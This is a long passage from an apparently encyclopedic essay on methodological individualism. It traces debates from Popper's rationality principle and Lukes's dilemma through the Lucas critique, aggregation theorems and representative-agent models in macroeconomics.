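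In *The Revolution in Anthropology* (1964), Ian Jarvie, a philosopher and anthropologist who had also studied with Popper, applied the method to a larger subject, the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members expected ships or aircraft to bring them European goods. Functionalists were good at explaining what keeps a society stable but had difficulty explaining movements that broke out suddenly and overturned old customs. Jarvie reconstructed the situation as the islanders saw it. Europeans received large quantities of goods that nobody had seen them make, and the islanders believed that important undertakings succeed only with the right ritual. The islanders could reasonably conclude that the Europeans knew a ritual they themselves did not know. This makes the cults much less puzzling, though it doesn't explain why they arose in one place and not in another where people had similar beliefs.

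### Why Popper kept a principle he thought false

In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), Popper called the rationality principle false but advised social scientists to keep it, even though he was famous for arguing that scientists should give up theories that fail tests. His counterexample is a flustered driver who desperately tries to park where there is no space. He still considered the principle a good approximation to the truth.

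Suppose our model predicts that Richard will wait at a red light, but he crosses. Either we have misdescribed his situation or he didn't act appropriately to it. Popper recommended blaming the description, mainly because we learn more that way. We may find, when we look at the situation again, that Richard's train leaves in one minute or that drivers at this crossing always stop for pedestrians, whereas deciding that he was foolish only adds another exception to a principle already known to have exceptions.

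He gave three further reasons for keeping the principle. First, it is nearly true, so a drastic failure is probably due mostly to the model. Second, theorists who gave it up could explain each awkward case by whatever folly fit. Third, we can only test whole theories against one another, so if the competing theories all assume that people act appropriately, a test between them gives no reason to reject that assumption.

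Many readers thought that Popper had contradicted himself. In *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, Lagueux (1993) defends him, arguing that by "false" Popper meant only that the rationality principle has occasional exceptions. But Lagueux objects that the argument from approximate truth works only on average. Our model of the flustered driver's situation may be entirely true, and then only the principle can be at fault.

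The philosopher Robert Nadeau, whom Lagueux discusses, accused Popper of using two principles. The first, that people act appropriately to the situation as it is, can be tested and is false. The second, that they act appropriately to the situation as they see it, may be impossible to refute, because we can make almost any action look appropriate by attributing a strange enough view to the person. Popper himself explained a madman's actions by his obsessions, and thought that a child adopts a neurosis as the best available way out of a situation it can't understand.

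Lagueux replies that people do not always act appropriately even to their situation as they see it. A pedestrian who jumps away from a car and collides with a cyclist he hadn't seen does act appropriately to what he saw. The driver does not, because he can see that there is no space and tries to park anyway. Lagueux admits that the line is hard to draw, since the driver may want to let off steam.

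Nadeau's criticism is the more serious one, but investigators can avoid the problem if they have evidence of people's aims and beliefs besides the action to be explained. For example, we can look up the timetable to find out whether Richard was late. But if our only evidence that the driver wanted to let off steam is that he kept trying to park, we haven't explained anything by saying that he wanted to.

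Popper's worry about arbitrariness is also less persuasive if people make mistakes in regular ways. *Popperian Situational Analysis* argues, against him, that people are often irrational in typical ways. For example, the claim that pedestrians in a hurry underestimate the speed of cars can be tested on other roads, so it is not just an ad hoc explanation of one case.

Popper also used "rationality" to mean a readiness to correct one's beliefs in the light of criticism, but the rationality principle doesn't assume that people have this readiness. Richard can act appropriately on a belief about traffic lights that he would never reconsider. Wettersten (2012), in *The Social Scientific Study of Rationality*, complains that Agassi shifts from one meaning to the other. Institutional individualism doesn't require people to be rational in either sense. Toboso points out that it is compatible with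 explaining people's actions by habit or by norms that they follow without calculation.

### What remains individualist?

Once institutions are among the causes, it is fair to ask why the position is called individualist. *Popperian Situational Analysis* argues that Popper's version is rather trivial and perhaps not a form of methodological individualism at all. It rules out a national spirit that controls people like puppets, but few social scientists believe in one. Hodgson similarly argues in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism* that the label is misleading when social structure is part of the explanation.

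Agassi (1979) himself wrote in *The Whole and Its Parts* that a compromise between mechanism and holism "is a victory for holism". Mechanists claim that a whole equals the sum of its parts, and holists only have to deny it. Similarly, moderate holists only have to find some social phenomena that facts about individuals aren't enough to explain. If traffic rules are social phenomena, as holists usually say, Agassi has conceded moderate holists' point about explanation.

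Agassi could reply that a rule is something people accept, and so a fact about individuals. In *Concepts and Society* (1972), Jarvie gave a defence of this kind, comparing people's ideas about their society to maps. A geographer who draws a river in the wrong place doesn't move the river, but people's ideas about society are part of the society that everyone else has to deal with. An institution can therefore be a real obstacle to each person, even though it consists only of what people think and do. This explains how Agassi can believe in both institutions and ontological individualism. It doesn't show that an explanation citing a rule must go on to describe the people who accept it, and Agassi didn't require that.

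Udehn graded individualist doctrines by how much of the explanation they leave to institutions. Hodgson quotes him as saying that some versions require social phenomena to be explained fully in terms of individuals, and others only partly. The table lists his main grades from strongest to weakest and applies each to the example of a man waiting at a red light.

| Version | What may do the explaining | Why the man waits |
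| --- | --- | --- |
| Social contract theory and the economic theory of general equilibrium | Individuals and their material circumstances | Whatever the answer, it must not take the traffic rules for granted |
| Weber, Mises and Hayek | Individuals, including their ideas about institutions | He believes that drivers stop only when the light changes |
| Institutional individualism | Individuals and existing institutions | There is a rule that drivers follow, and he wants to cross safely |
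| Structural individualism | Individuals, institutions and social positions | He is an ordinary pedestrian, and not a police officer with authority to stop the traffic |

The most important division is between the second and third versions. According to Udehn, Weber and the Austrian economists tried to explain institutions but did not use them as causes. In *Methodological Individualism and Reductionism*, Di Iorio (2023) rejects this reading, which he illustrates with a European tourist who drinks beer on the street in an American city, unaware that this is illegal. A police officer stops him, so the law constrains him whatever he believes. Di Iorio replies that individualists explain such constraints by beliefs that many people share and by what happens when people act on them, and never meant to explain them by one person's opinion.

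Di Iorio is right about the example, because the officer's beliefs and those of her superiors explain why she intervenes. The charge against Weber is also weak, because he wrote about officials who act on their belief in the state. When Bulle and Di Iorio told Agassi that earlier individualists had not ignored institutions, he asked why Menger insisted that institutions are unintended when legislation is so common. But Menger had allowed for legislation. Agassi's position was less new than he claimed, although he stated more plainly than earlier individualists did that an explanation may contain institutions.

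### The regress of institutions

If people always act under institutions, we can explain each institution only by actions that took place under other institutions. Toboso discusses a case from Virginia that the economist Warren Samuels studied. A fungus lives harmlessly on red cedars and then destroys the fruit and leaves of nearby apple trees. In 1914 the legislature empowered a state official to have cedars destroyed, without compensating their owners, if they were infected and stood within two miles of an orchard. Until then, apple growers had to pay a neighbour to cut down his cedars. Afterwards, a cedar owner who wanted to keep his trees had to offer payment.

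The cedar owners challenged the law under the Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution and lost. To explain the new law, we need to know what powers the legislature had as well as who wanted the law. Those powers came from earlier political decisions, which other people made under still earlier institutions, and however far back we go, we never reach people who acted without institutions.

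This regress doesn't make the explanation of the 1914 law defective. We can explain someone's birth by her parents' actions without explaining how the parents were born or identifying a first human being. The regress is a problem only for someone who has promised to eliminate institutions from explanations altogether, as Popper thought believers in psychologism had. Mill conceded that, after the first few steps of history, the influence of earlier generations outweighs everything else, and that nobody could calculate the course of history from human nature. Agassi didn't promise to eliminate institutions, so his explanations can start with ones that already exist.

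The claim that change always takes place within *wider* institutions is harder to accept. If there is a widest institution, such as a country's constitution, the claim seems to imply that nobody could change it. A more defensible claim is that people never change all their institutions at once, since even revolutionaries who abolish a constitution still rely on a common language, customs and one another's promises.

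Like Watkins, Agassi can't use the causal history to show that individuals are more fundamental than institutions, so he has to rely on his claim that only individuals have aims.

### Only people have aims

That claim commits institutional individualism to denying that institutions have aims, which looser versions of individualism can accept. Someone who thinks that individuals can explain every social phenomenon may still believe that a bank has aims, provided that facts about its directors and staff explain why it has them. Agassi, however, said in the discussion with Bulle and Di Iorio that institutions have no aims of their own, and that "this holds for whole societies too". He added that the only comment he ever got from Popper on his paper, and only after asking, was that Popper liked this assertion.

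Agassi did not deny that people cooperate. On Toboso's reading, they can act in groups and adopt aims that they regard as someone else's. If a bank caps withdrawals in order to stay open until Friday, Agassi would say that some people gave it that aim, or acted on what they thought was in its interest. This description is natural if the directors agreed on the purpose, but less so if each voted for the cap for unrelated private reasons, because it may then be hard to find anyone who gave the bank its aim. Agassi could say that the bank had no such aim in this case, and that the decision only had the effect of keeping it open.

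His rule has the advantage of stopping writers from blaming impersonal forces for what particular people did. Toboso complains that many holist accounts make it difficult to discover who is responsible. But a social scientist can look for the people responsible for the cap without assuming that the bank has no aims.

Situational logic doesn't support the rule either. We could put the bank in Richard's place, with staying open as its aim and its accounts as its knowledge, and predict that it will cap withdrawals. If such predictions kept succeeding, we would have no reason under Popper's method to reject the model merely because its actor isn't a person. Agassi needed a separate argument that an organised group can't have aims, and Popper's remark that he liked the conclusion doesn't provide one.

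## Lukes's dilemma that the doctrine is trivially true or false (1968 onwards)

Agassi openly allowed institutions into individualist explanations. In 1968 Lukes argued that these explanations already included institutions, because most statements about individuals presuppose them. He concluded that methodological individualism is implausible if it excludes such statements and pointless if it admits them.

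Lukes began with the truisms that society consists of people and that institutions consist of people plus rules and roles. Methodological individualists go further and claim that only facts about individuals can explain social phenomena. Lukes therefore asked what counts as a fact about an individual.

### Four kinds of fact about individuals

The table gives Lukes's answer and applies it to the failed bank.

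| Kind of fact | Lukes's examples | In the failed bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | Genes, brain states | Stress hormones rise in 130 people |
| Psychological, with no reference to a social setting | Aggression, gratification, response to a stimulus | Each of them is afraid and wants relief |
| Social, but not tied to any particular institution | Cooperation, power, esteem | They trust their neighbours' judgment and copy them |
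| Tied to particular institutions | Cashing cheques, saluting, voting | They withdraw their savings |

Lukes regarded these as points on a continuum. Voting Labour, for example, is further along it than voting.

An economist using only the first three kinds of fact can say that frightened people copied one another and crowded into a building, but that would also describe people sheltering from a storm. She can't say what they wanted there, or why the last thirty in the queue got nothing. For that she has to add that each of them had a deposit, that the bank paid in order of arrival, and that it had enough cash to pay only a hundred people. The explanation then works, but it refers to deposits, which can't exist without a bank.

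Some social scientists tried to work with the lower grades. The psychologist H. J. Eysenck wanted to explain political attitudes by the central nervous system. Lukes objected that Eysenck could identify those attitudes only in social terms. He added that nobody had shown how the nervous system could explain their historical and economic context, or shown that the context made no difference. The sociologist George Homans preferred explanations based on elementary forms of face-to-face behaviour, which he thought all mankind shared. Lukes allowed that Homans might be right, but replied that the differences between institutions would still need explaining.

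Lukes did not object to explanations of the most social kind, which are very common in history and sociology, but he denied that they have any special status. They presuppose facts about institutions, so anyone who offers them has "swept [those facts] under the carpet" rather than eliminated them.

### The dilemma

We can set out the argument like this:

1. Methodological individualists accept an explanation as final only if it refers exclusively to facts about individuals.
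2. Either these facts may presuppose particular institutions, or they may not.
3. If they may not, the rule excludes most of the explanations that sociologists and anthropologists give, and nobody has provided a good reason to exclude them.
4. If they may, the permitted explanations still depend on social facts, and the rule only makes us say "the bank teller" instead of "the bank".
5. The rule is therefore either unjustified or empty.

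Lukes pointed out that nobody had produced the explanations the restrictive rule requires. Somebody still might, so this doesn't quite show that the rule is false. But the mere possibility isn't a good enough reason for researchers to give up explanations that already work.

The claim that the permissive rule is empty is more doubtful, because an explanation can presuppose something without using it to explain anything. If we say that a chess player lost because she left her queen unprotected, we presuppose the rules of chess. But the rules were the same for both players, so they don't explain why she lost and her opponent won. Similarly, "depositors withdrew their savings" presupposes a bank but doesn't specify how much cash it held. An individualist can allow the word "withdraw" and still reject an explanation that ends with the bank's low reserve and doesn't explain why the managers lent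 so much. That demand may be unreasonable, but it is for more information, not just different words.

### Individuals alone, or individuals and their relations

In 2007 Hodgson gave a version of the dilemma that doesn't depend on vocabulary. He asked whether individualists want to explain social phenomena in terms of individuals alone, or in terms of individuals and the relations between them.

Hodgson claimed that nobody has ever explained a social phenomenon in terms of individuals alone. He called this a "folk theorem", because he had arguments for it but no formal proof, and said that a single counterexample would undermine it. Udehn had suggested social contract theory and general equilibrium theory, which explains the prices of all goods together, as counterexamples. But people who make a contract need a language and some means of enforcement, and people who trade need property rights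 that they can transfer. The economist Kenneth Arrow, a leading equilibrium theorist, agreed that general equilibrium theory requires social elements. Some economists have used game theory to explain how rules arise, but they have to start with a game, which already has rules.

Hodgson accepted explanations that include relations between individuals. But social theorists usually define a social structure as a set of such relations, so these explanations involve structures as well as individuals. A production manager, for example, has powers that come from her position, not her character. Hodgson therefore thought "methodological structuralism" would be as accurate a name for this approach as "methodological individualism".

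He said himself that this is a complaint about a label. An individualist can also use the definition in reply. If a structure is only individuals related in certain ways, then explaining something by a structure means explaining it by individuals and their relations.

The broader version, which allows social structure in explanations, is also less trivial than it looks. Hodgson wrote that we always have to start from structures *and* individuals. An economist who attributes the bank's failure only to a low reserve and a slump hasn't mentioned any individuals, so this rule can exclude the explanation even though moderate holists accept it.

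### Miller's restrictive version

Miller thought that critics such as Lukes had spent two decades attacking versions of individualism that constrained no working social scientist, but had not addressed the influential version he found in Watkins. In that version, rock-bottom explanations must appeal to people's own reasons, including those they would acknowledge if they were sincere, remembered clearly and weren't repressing anything. This rule avoids both sides of Lukes's dilemma because a reasonable person could accept it and because it excludes explanations that many social scientists give.

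Miller rejected the rule anyway, because it would lead researchers to dismiss hypotheses that deserve a test. His main example is the belief of leading capitalists that the interests of big business coincide with the nation's. Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, used to say, "What is good for General Motors is good for America." Marxists think that such people hold this belief, despite having overwhelming evidence against it, because it gives them peace of mind and helps them persuade others. The capitalists would sincerely deny that these were their reasons. Miller needed to show only that we shouldn't dismiss the Marxist explanation before looking at the evidence, not that it is right.

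He took another example from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's work on the Azande of the southern Sudan. The Azande believed that all the sons of a male witch are witches, so one proven witch should have implicated every man related to him through the male line. In practice they suspected at most his immediate family. If they had drawn the wider conclusion, nearly everyone would soon have counted as a witch, and accusations would no longer have served to restrain people from getting much richer than their neighbours. Miller thought that the Azande's interest in keeping this restraint explained why they didn't draw the conclusion, although none of them had that as their reason.

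The case of the capitalists is more convincing. A man who deceives himself gets the peace of mind, so we can see how his need might produce his belief. But the benefit of limiting accusations goes to a whole village, and Miller doesn't explain how that benefit stops any particular person from drawing an inference. Perhaps people had no practical reason to think about distant cousins.

Miller also argued that listing the individual causes of an event may not explain it. In March 1848 somebody fired two shots at a crowd in Berlin, and a workers' uprising followed. The historian Eduard Meyer thought tensions were so high that any accident would have started the uprising, and Weber agreed that in that case the shots were historically irrelevant. Miller concluded that if something would have happened anyway, social scientists have to explain why it would have. He allowed that other people may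 have other interests. If a murderer shoots a woman whom someone else has tied to a railway line, a jury wants to know who shot her, even though the next train would have killed her.

This is a good argument against explaining the uprising by the particular people who started it, but it is weaker against Watkins, who allowed explanations in terms of typical, anonymous individuals. The tensions in Berlin presumably included what thousands of workers wanted and resented, and those were reasons to revolt regardless of who fired the shots.

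### What the founders wanted

Di Iorio accepts that nobody can translate all social terms into individual ones. "Nation X is richer than nation Y", for example, doesn't mean that every member of X is richer than every member of Y. But he denies that Menger, Weber or Hayek ever wanted such a translation. Weber explained capitalism in northern Europe as the unintended result of the actions of Calvinist entrepreneurs, who took success in business as a sign of divine election. He then described how capitalism came to restrict how people live. His explanation therefore includes a religion and an economic system as well as individuals.

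In the most recent defence of the founders, *What Is Methodological Individualism?*, Bulle (2025) attributes two main ideas to Menger, Weber and the sociologist Georg Simmel. The first is that social phenomena have their causes at the level of individuals. The second is that people act on their interpretations, which depend on socially constructed meanings. If she is right, Lukes's scale doesn't measure how individualist an explanation is, since Weber's individuals are at the social end of the scale and his explanations are individualist because these people act for reasons. Bulle thinks Watkins departed from this approach, and she attributes the long controversy mainly to the participants' different theories of knowledge.

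The critics had some basis for attributing the cruder view to individualists, however. Lukes quotes Jarvie as saying that "army" is merely the plural of "soldier", and that we can reduce all statements about the army to statements about particular soldiers. Di Iorio himself admits that some individualists, including Homans, held simplistic versions of the doctrine.

More than fifty years after his article, Lukes discussed these objections with his critics in *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts* (Lukes, Bulle and Di Iorio). He agreed that neither Menger nor Weber wanted to ban social vocabulary. In 2006 he had already restricted his original objections to one of three variants of individualism. He had also called the demand for microfoundations much more defensible, because it lets social scientists consider how society shapes what people want. But he still thinks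 Mises, Hayek and Popper largely missed Durkheim's point that people experience moral norms as pressures from outside that existed before them and will outlast them, even though the norms exist only within individuals.

Lukes thus conceded the point about history, but his argument still works against anyone who does want to keep institutions out of explanations. The defence of the founders also risks making individualism trivial. Di Iorio says that individualists oppose the idea that social forces determine people's actions mechanically, whatever those people think. Few present-day holists believe that, so if individualism requires no more than rejecting it, almost everyone is an individualist. This is close to what Lukes meant by calling the permissive version pointless.

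### What Elster meant by "trivially true"

In 1989 the social theorist Jon Elster, who had already criticised much of Marx's work on individualist grounds, seemed to accept that the doctrine is trivial. *Methodological individualism today* quotes his statement that to explain institutions and social change is to show how they arise from the actions and interactions of individuals, a view he called "trivially true".

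Elster meant that the doctrine is too obvious to need much defence, not that it is useless. In *What's the Alternative?*, Elster (2023) repeats the phrase and suggests why intelligent people disagree. We encounter institutions and values as given, and although they are all products of what earlier people did, "their history is not written on their faces".

This is a plausible account of why institutions seem independent of us, but the 1989 statement combines the near-truism that institutions result from what people do with the disputed claim that we can explain institutions *only* by showing how they result from it. By 2023 Elster preferred to call individualism an injunction to look for microfoundations, which can be good or bad advice but is neither true nor false.

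Even a truism can be useful if people contradict it. Arrow once suggested that some social norms might be society's reactions to market failures. Elster objects that only people react, not societies, and that many norms persist although they do harm. He prefers Alexis de Tocqueville's account of religion in America. Tocqueville thought that people in democracies turn to religion because they find complete freedom hard to bear. He also thought that religion benefited society by restraining them, but he didn't use that benefit to explain why they were religious.

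Elster also complains that political scientists often treat a state as a single actor with consistent preferences. They then struggle to explain why a leader might start a war to distract people from unrest at home.

### A rule that allows social terms

These replies suggest a rule that Lukes didn't consider. It allows social scientists to use social terms and cite institutions, so they can mention a bank when they describe a bank run. But it forbids them to leave a group's purposes unexplained or to explain people's actions by mechanisms that bypass their reasons. The rule isn't trivial, because it excludes Arrow's suggestion about norms and Miller's account of the capitalists.

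The ban on unexplained group purposes is worth keeping. Anyone who says that a norm exists because society needed it should explain how the need led people to follow the norm. Perhaps they noticed the problem and agreed on a solution, or perhaps groups that had the norm grew faster, as Hayek thought. In a discussion published with colleagues, Lukes values microfoundations as a guard against applying the language of human agency to "disembodied collectivities" such as class or culture. The ban leaves open whether an organised group can have purposes. Someone who attributes a purpose to a bank could explain it by the procedures its directors and staff use to make and carry out plans.

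The ban on mechanisms that bypass people's reasons is much harder to defend. People deceive themselves and act from habit or panic, and even Watkins made an exception for panicking crowds. We shouldn't use a rule of method to decide in advance how much of social life such behaviour explains. Individualists can fairly ask for evidence that a proposed mechanism operates in the people concerned. Psychologists could look for such evidence among business leaders, but Miller doesn't describe a mechanism they could look for among the Azande.

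Part of the rule therefore survives, but that part is weaker than methodological individualism. As Lukes noted in 1968, one can reject what Popper called holism without becoming a methodological individualist. An economist who explains bank failures by low reserves doesn't attribute purposes to banks and doesn't have to deny that depositors have reasons. She can follow the surviving part of the rule and still regard her explanation as complete.

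## Microfoundations in macroeconomics and the representative agent (1972 onwards)

An economist who explains bank failures by low reserves can reasonably stop there if the relation between the two is reliable. In the 1970s macroeconomists, who study whole economies, began to suspect that many such relations were unreliable because they depended on what people expected the government to do. They tried to fix this by deriving equations about the whole economy from the choices of individuals, which they called giving macroeconomics microfoundations. Sociologists such as James Coleman would also demand microfoundations in their own field.

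### The Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips, who had corrected Watkins about negative feedback, published a study of unemployment and wage rises in Britain over nearly a century. Economists soon built a similar relation between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve, into the large statistical models they used to advise governments. The models implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argued that such models were no use for predicting the effects of a new policy, however well they forecast the next few quarters.

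A small model shows why. Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and half a point lower for every point by which inflation exceeds their expectations:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For thirty years inflation varies between 0 and 4%, and people always expect 2%. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment finds a perfectly stable relation, unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. She tells the government that it can have 4% unemployment if it accepts 6% inflation.

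| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment by the old relation | Actual unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average year before the policy | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| First year of the policy | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| After people come to expect it | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

The policy works for a year. Then people expect 6% inflation, and unemployment goes back to where it started. To get it down to 4% again, the government would have to surprise everyone with inflation of 10%.

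Lucas's own model is about output, and it explains why surprises matter at all. A baker finds that she can charge more for bread. Perhaps people want more bread, and then she should bake more. Or perhaps all prices have risen, and then she has no reason to. She has to guess from experience. If τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level, her best guess attributes this share of a surprising price rise to bread itself:

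θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Output responds to surprises in proportion to θ. If τ² is 3 and σ² is 1, θ is 3/4. If the government then tries to exploit this relation with erratic bursts of inflation, and this raises σ² to 9, θ falls to 1/4 and a surprise of the same size has a third of its former effect.

Lucas applied the same reasoning to a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates had assumed that firms expect any credit to be permanent. But governments often use these credits to stimulate investment in a slump, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasts one year and returns after five could have about four and a half times the estimated effect, or about seven times in the extreme case of frequent but always brief credits.

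He argued more generally that the equations in these models summarise people's decisions, and that people decide differently when they expect a different policy, so a change of policy changes the equations. This is a better argument for looking at individuals than Watkins's, because it identifies a mistake that economists will make if they ignore individuals.

Lucas's argument supports a weaker claim than methodological individualism, however. The equation that includes expected inflation still relates large-scale variables, and it still holds after the change of policy in the table. If the government also makes prices more erratic, the 0.5 in the equation will change too, and the economist will have to find out how sellers interpret prices. How much she must find out about individuals depends on which relations a policy would disturb. Lucas gave no reason to think that every relation between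 aggregates breaks down in this way, and he said that his conclusion seldom mattered for short-term forecasts.

### One household for the whole economy

Economists who accepted Lucas's argument wanted to derive their equations from people who choose the best option available to them. But an economy contains millions of households with different incomes and tastes. Most macroeconomists avoided this difficulty by assuming that all households together choose as one *representative agent* would, a single household that receives the nation's income and decides how much the nation will consume, save and work.

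Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains why macroeconomists found the representative agent so attractive. Besides microfoundations, they wanted models with a single, stable equilibrium, meaning one set of prices at which supply equals demand and to which the economy returns after a disturbance. Without this, economists can't say what a new tax will do, because the economy might end up in any of several states. Treating the economy's demand as that of one textbook individual guarantees such an equilibrium, whereas adding up the demands of many such individuals does not.

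### What aggregate demand inherits from individuals

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu established this in a series of results that began in 1972. They considered an economy in which people only trade what they already own. At any given prices, a person's *excess demand* for a good is the amount she wants minus the amount she has. If we add these up over everyone, we get the excess demand of the whole economy. As Kirman states the results, the sum inherits only three properties from rational individuals:

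- It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices doesn't make demand jump.
- Its total value is zero, because nobody spends more than their goods are worth (economists call this Walras's law).
- It depends only on relative prices, so nothing changes if every price doubles.

Debreu proved in 1974 that total excess demand need not have any other properties. For any function with these three properties, we can construct a group of people with ordinary preferences and possessions whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above a minimum, which we can set as low as we like.

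Total demand can respond oddly to prices because a change in prices also changes who is rich. If the price of wheat rises, wheat farmers have more to spend and their customers have less. If the farmers spend most of their gains on wheat, total demand for wheat can rise with its price. Supply and demand might then balance at 2, 5 and 9 pounds a sack, and we couldn't predict which price to expect just from knowing that everyone is rational. The group may also choose inconsistently, which a textbook individual never does. It may choose one collection of goods when it could have had another, and later choose the second when it could have had the first.

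Kirman and K. J. Koch showed in 1986 that Debreu's result still holds when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income, so the problem does not depend on people being implausibly different from one another.

These theorems don't count against ontological or explanatory individualism. In the models they describe, individuals determine everything that happens, and anyone who knew all their preferences and possessions could calculate total demand. The theorems leave open whether real markets behave well, but they show that if they do, the rationality of the people in them isn't enough to explain it. We also need to know how preferences and incomes vary across the population.

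### When aggregation works

Suppose the government takes a pound from a rich woman and gives it to a poor man. She would have spent 10 pence of it on food, and he spends 40. Total spending on food rises by 30 pence although total income is the same, so a single household whose spending depends only on total income could not reproduce the change. Redistribution will always leave total spending on each good unchanged only if everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way, at all prices and incomes. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, credits this condition to Giovanni Antonelli in 1886 and W. M. Gorman in 1953, and calls it unrealistic.

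Economists can relax this requirement if they restrict how incomes change. For example, even if people's tastes differ, a representative agent exists if each person always receives the same share of total income and, as they get richer, keeps dividing their spending between goods in the same proportions. But such a model can't assess the many policies that are meant to change people's shares of income. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that very special preferences are also needed for a representative agent whose preferences have the same structure as those of the people represented.

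Jerison (2023) explains in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* that a representative consumer also exists if income is always distributed in the way some planner would judge best. The representative then has the planner's preferences. This would be an odd foundation for an individualist, since the aims in the model belong to someone who decides what everybody else should have.

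The most interesting route relies on differences between people. Werner Hildenbrand proved in 1983 that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population, demand for each good falls as its price rises, even though this isn't true of every individual. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in 1991 in which preferences are so spread out that total demand is well behaved as long as people stay within their budgets, even if they aren't maximising anything. This resembles the crowd leaving Watkins's symmetrical room, which he treated as an exception to his rule. If Grandmont's example is a good guide to real markets, the exception may include some of the main regularities in economics.

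### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Kirman's best-known objection applies even when a representative agent exists. Economists often judge a policy by whether it makes the representative agent better off. But Kirman shows, using an idea he credits to Jerison, that the representative agent can prefer one of two situations while every person it represents prefers the other.

His example has two people and two goods. Both people have the same income and face the same prices, so they can afford the same combinations, but they choose different ones. Prices and income then change, and both people choose again. We can add up their purchases in each situation and draw preferences for an imaginary consumer who would choose exactly these totals. Both people prefer the second situation, but the imaginary consumer prefers the first.

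This is possible because the two totals show only what the imaginary consumer chose from what he could afford in each situation. If neither total was affordable in the other situation, his choices don't directly reveal which he prefers. We have to infer his ranking from what he would choose at all the prices in between, and those choices can produce the wrong ranking.

Jerison's paper of 1997 has a numerical example in which we can follow this happening. Two consumers have equal incomes, and the price of one good gradually doubles. We ask how much extra income would leave each of them as well off as before, and how much would satisfy the representative:

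1. When the price first rises a little, one consumer needs slightly more compensation than the other, because she buys more of the good.
2. The representative buys the average amount, so he needs only the average compensation. That would leave the first consumer slightly worse off than before.
3. Jerison chose preferences such that people who become even slightly worse off buy much less of this good. The average purchase therefore drops.
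4. Because the representative now buys less of the good, the next rise in its price seems to cost him little. The compensation he needs soon falls too far behind for the second consumer as well.

When the price doubles, each real consumer needs 75% more income to stay as well off as before, but the representative agent needs only 12% more. If the government doubles the price and raises everyone's income by 40%, both people are worse off, but an economist who judges welfare by the representative agent concludes that society is better off.

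The third step requires unusual tastes, and Jerison doesn't think economists should give up representative agents because of it. He shows that large disagreements can't arise if people's shares of income are fixed and they buy more of every good as they get richer. In two examples based on standard models of economic growth, the compensation that real people needed differed from the representative's by less than 3.4%. This is reassuring about welfare judgments in those models, but it doesn't answer Kirman's other objections, because Jerison considers only cases in which the representative buys exactly what people buy in total.

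### Individualism in form only

Kirman says that representative-agent models provide "pseudo-microfoundations". Kevin Hoover, a philosopher and historian of economics, developed the point into an argument about reduction, notably in *The Methodology of Empirical Macroeconomics* (2001). The representative agent's income is national income, and its consumption is national consumption. An economist who derives an equation from its choices is therefore describing aggregates as if they belonged to a person, rather than explaining them by individuals. In Hoover's view, such models keep the mathematical form of individual choice but skip the step from individuals to the economy, which microfoundations were supposed to supply.

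Hoover is right that these models aren't individualist in any sense that Weber or Watkins would recognise. Watkins's typical worker asks for a rise and his typical employer grants it, but a representative household has nobody to bargain with. Its choices are supposed to match the total for all households, so it isn't a typical household either. The representative agent is in effect a society that makes decisions as one person would, although Schumpeter had said that society has no brain.

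Defenders of the representative agent usually call it a useful idealisation, like a frictionless surface in physics. The economist Arthur Lewbel, whom Kirman quotes, called its use in most macroeconomic work illegitimate, but expected it to continue because it "vastly simplifies a great deal of macro work and thought". Kirman compares using it for this reason to looking for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there.

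A better version of the defence is that the model with one household is a first approximation, to which economists can add more kinds of people later. Hoover replied in a 2015 article that this is an "eschatological justification", which relies on a perfected model that nobody has yet built. The possibility of adding people later gives us no reason to trust the simple model's conclusions now. We would have to know that those conclusions would still hold after the additions.

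When aggregate data conflict with a representative-agent model, the reason may only be that a nation isn't one person. Kirman discusses the puzzle of why American consumption was smoother than a standard theory predicted, given how income changed. Economists tried to solve it by attributing ever more elaborate foresight to the representative agent. Richard Clarida showed in 1991 that a population of people of different ages, each of whom obeys the theory and saves for retirement, can produce roughly the observed smoothness. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) modelled an economy of varied households and found that a single household could account for its totals only if that household's tastes changed over time or broke the standard assumptions about preferences.

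### Models of unequal households

Cheaper computing has since allowed economists to test the idealisation by replacing it. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, asked how a cut in interest rates leads people to spend more. (HANK stands for "heterogeneous agent New Keynesian", and New Keynesian models assume that prices adjust slowly.) *Direct* effects would occur even if nobody's income from work changed. For example, people save less because saving earns less. *Indirect* effects occur because the extra spending creates work and raises incomes, which people then spend.

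In the simplest model with a representative agent, the direct share of the total effect is η / (ρ + η), where η measures how quickly interest rates return to normal and ρ is the rate at which the household discounts the future. In this model, ρ is also the share of a temporary increase in income that the household spends. Realistic quarterly values are about 0.5 for η and 0.005 for ρ, so the direct share is about 99%. The household spends hardly any of a temporary gain because it plans over an infinite future.

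Real people behave differently. Studies of American tax rebates suggest that households spend 15 to 25% of a rebate within three months. Kaplan and his co-authors therefore gave the households in their model uncertain earnings and two kinds of wealth, one they can spend at once and one, such as a house or a pension, that is costly to draw on. About 30% of households in the model have none of the first kind, and roughly two thirds of these have some of the second. These households respond little to interest rates but spend much of any increase in their wages.

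The table compares this model with two simpler ones that are otherwise as similar to it as possible.

| Households in the model | Change in consumption relative to the change in the interest rate | Direct share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One representative household | −2.07 | 94% |
| Some that spend all their income and some that plan ahead | −2.77 | 50% |
| Many, with different earnings and wealth | −2.93 | 19% |

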